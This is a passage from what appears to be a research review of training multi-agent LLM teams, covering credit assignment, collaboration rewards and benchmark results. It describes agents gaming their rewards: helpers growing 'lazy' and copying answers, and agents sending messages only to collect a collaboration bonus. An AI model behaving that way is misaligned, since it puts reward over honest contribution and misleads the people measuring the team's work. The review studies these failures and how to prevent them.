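A developer can avoid dividing credit between agents by training only one of them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has a lead agent that splits a task among helpers. According to Zarov and colleagues, its developers trained the lead and froze the helpers because it was unclear how to assign credit and training was unstable. Zhang's survey of such teams gives K2.5's reported scale as up to 100 helpers and 1,500 coordinated steps. Its successor, K2.6, raised these limits to 300 helpers and 4,000 steps.

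When the helpers are frozen, training can neither make them lazy nor teach them to cooperate. The lead has to learn which jobs they do well and how to word its requests. Its reward signal is still noisy, because a good request is scored like a bad one when the helper happens to fail.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains the main agent and its helpers together. The team earns a reward only for a correct final answer, but a separate rubric adjusts how much of the credit each helper receives. The trained models gave better answers on five benchmarks. *JADE* (2026) keeps the shared reward but also penalizes individual agents for output in the wrong format. Since only that agent controls its format, the penalty gives it a clear signal without affecting its teammates, unlike the deductions for faulty tool calls in Avalon.

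*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a reward that directly encourages collaboration. It combines a task reward, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for the time taken by the longest chain of dependent work. If a lead plans for 10 minutes, two teammates work in parallel for 30 minutes each, and the lead combines their results in another 10, the agents have worked for 80 minutes in total but the longest chain is 50. A message that keeps a teammate waiting can lengthen the chain, so the penalty discourages agents from sending messages just to earn the bonus.

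The developers compared teams with single agents at the same deadlines. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild existing programs, teams solved 30.0% of tasks within eight hours and single agents solved 20.4%. On FrontierSWE, a harder programming test, teams scored 32.9% after 20 hours and single agents scored 28.2%. These preliminary results compare the best team setup with the best single-agent setup, and a team can do far more computing before the same deadline. The published comparison also doesn't include teams trained without the collaboration bonus, so it doesn't show whether the bonus helped.

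In a more even comparison with the same model, *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) gave each of eight tasks to about 100 separate agents and to ten teams of ten, with the same time limit per agent. Teams did better on three tasks, separate agents on two, and they tied on three. On one of the tasks where teams did better, their lead shrank from 11% with ten agents to 2% with 100.

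### Possible reasons for the different results

Training increased helping in Avalon and laziness in ReMA, but the agents shared one model in both, so shared weights can't explain the difference. Sharing weights ended the laziness in Fetch, but it evidently isn't enough to prevent laziness in every team.

The contrast may also be smaller than it looks, because Zarov and colleagues didn't measure how much each specialist influenced the result. In their long tasks, the amount of code grew roughly as the number of specialists to the power of 0.41. At that rate, eight specialists write about 2.3 times as much code as one, so each writes, on average, less than a third as much as one working alone. Some specialists were reviewing or testing, and many tasks had a fixed amount of code to write, but some specialists may have contributed very little.

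The deadline could plausibly explain a real difference. Suppose a program takes one agent eight hours to write and the deadline is in five. One agent would finish five eighths of it, but two agents who each spend one hour coordinating and four hours writing could finish the whole program. In ReMA, the agents took turns on short problems, so a second agent never saved time. But the remedy made the reasoner contribute without a deadline, so time pressure isn't necessary.

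The division of roles may also matter. ReMA's planner could solve a problem by itself, leaving the reasoner only to copy the answer. When Zhang and colleagues told the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoner, and the reasoner never to give a blank reply, the gap in influence between the two narrowed and accuracy rose from 74.4% to 75.6%. Avalon's chief executive could give a specialist a separate job, such as testing, and the deduction for hiring too few specialists discouraged it from doing everything alone.

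Avalon's training also used far more attempts per step, 3,200 at first and 14,400 at the end, compared with 128 for Zhang and colleagues. If half the teams have a habit that raises their score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the difference is 2.8 standard errors with 3,200 attempts, enough to stand out from chance, but about 0.6 with 128. Zarov and colleagues write that their method needed large batches. However, a large batch only reduces noise. If ReMA's formula favours short dialogues, more attempts would teach the agents that preference more reliably.

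Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time. Zarov and colleagues say they couldn't afford to train a lone agent on the same tasks with the same amount of computing. They also report no versions of Avalon with separate weights, individual credit, smaller batches or no deadline. A cheaper experiment would be to take the finished model, replace one specialist's work with a blank, let the rest of the team continue, and measure how far the score falls. This would show which specialists the team needs, and whether the agents that offer the most help also contribute the most.
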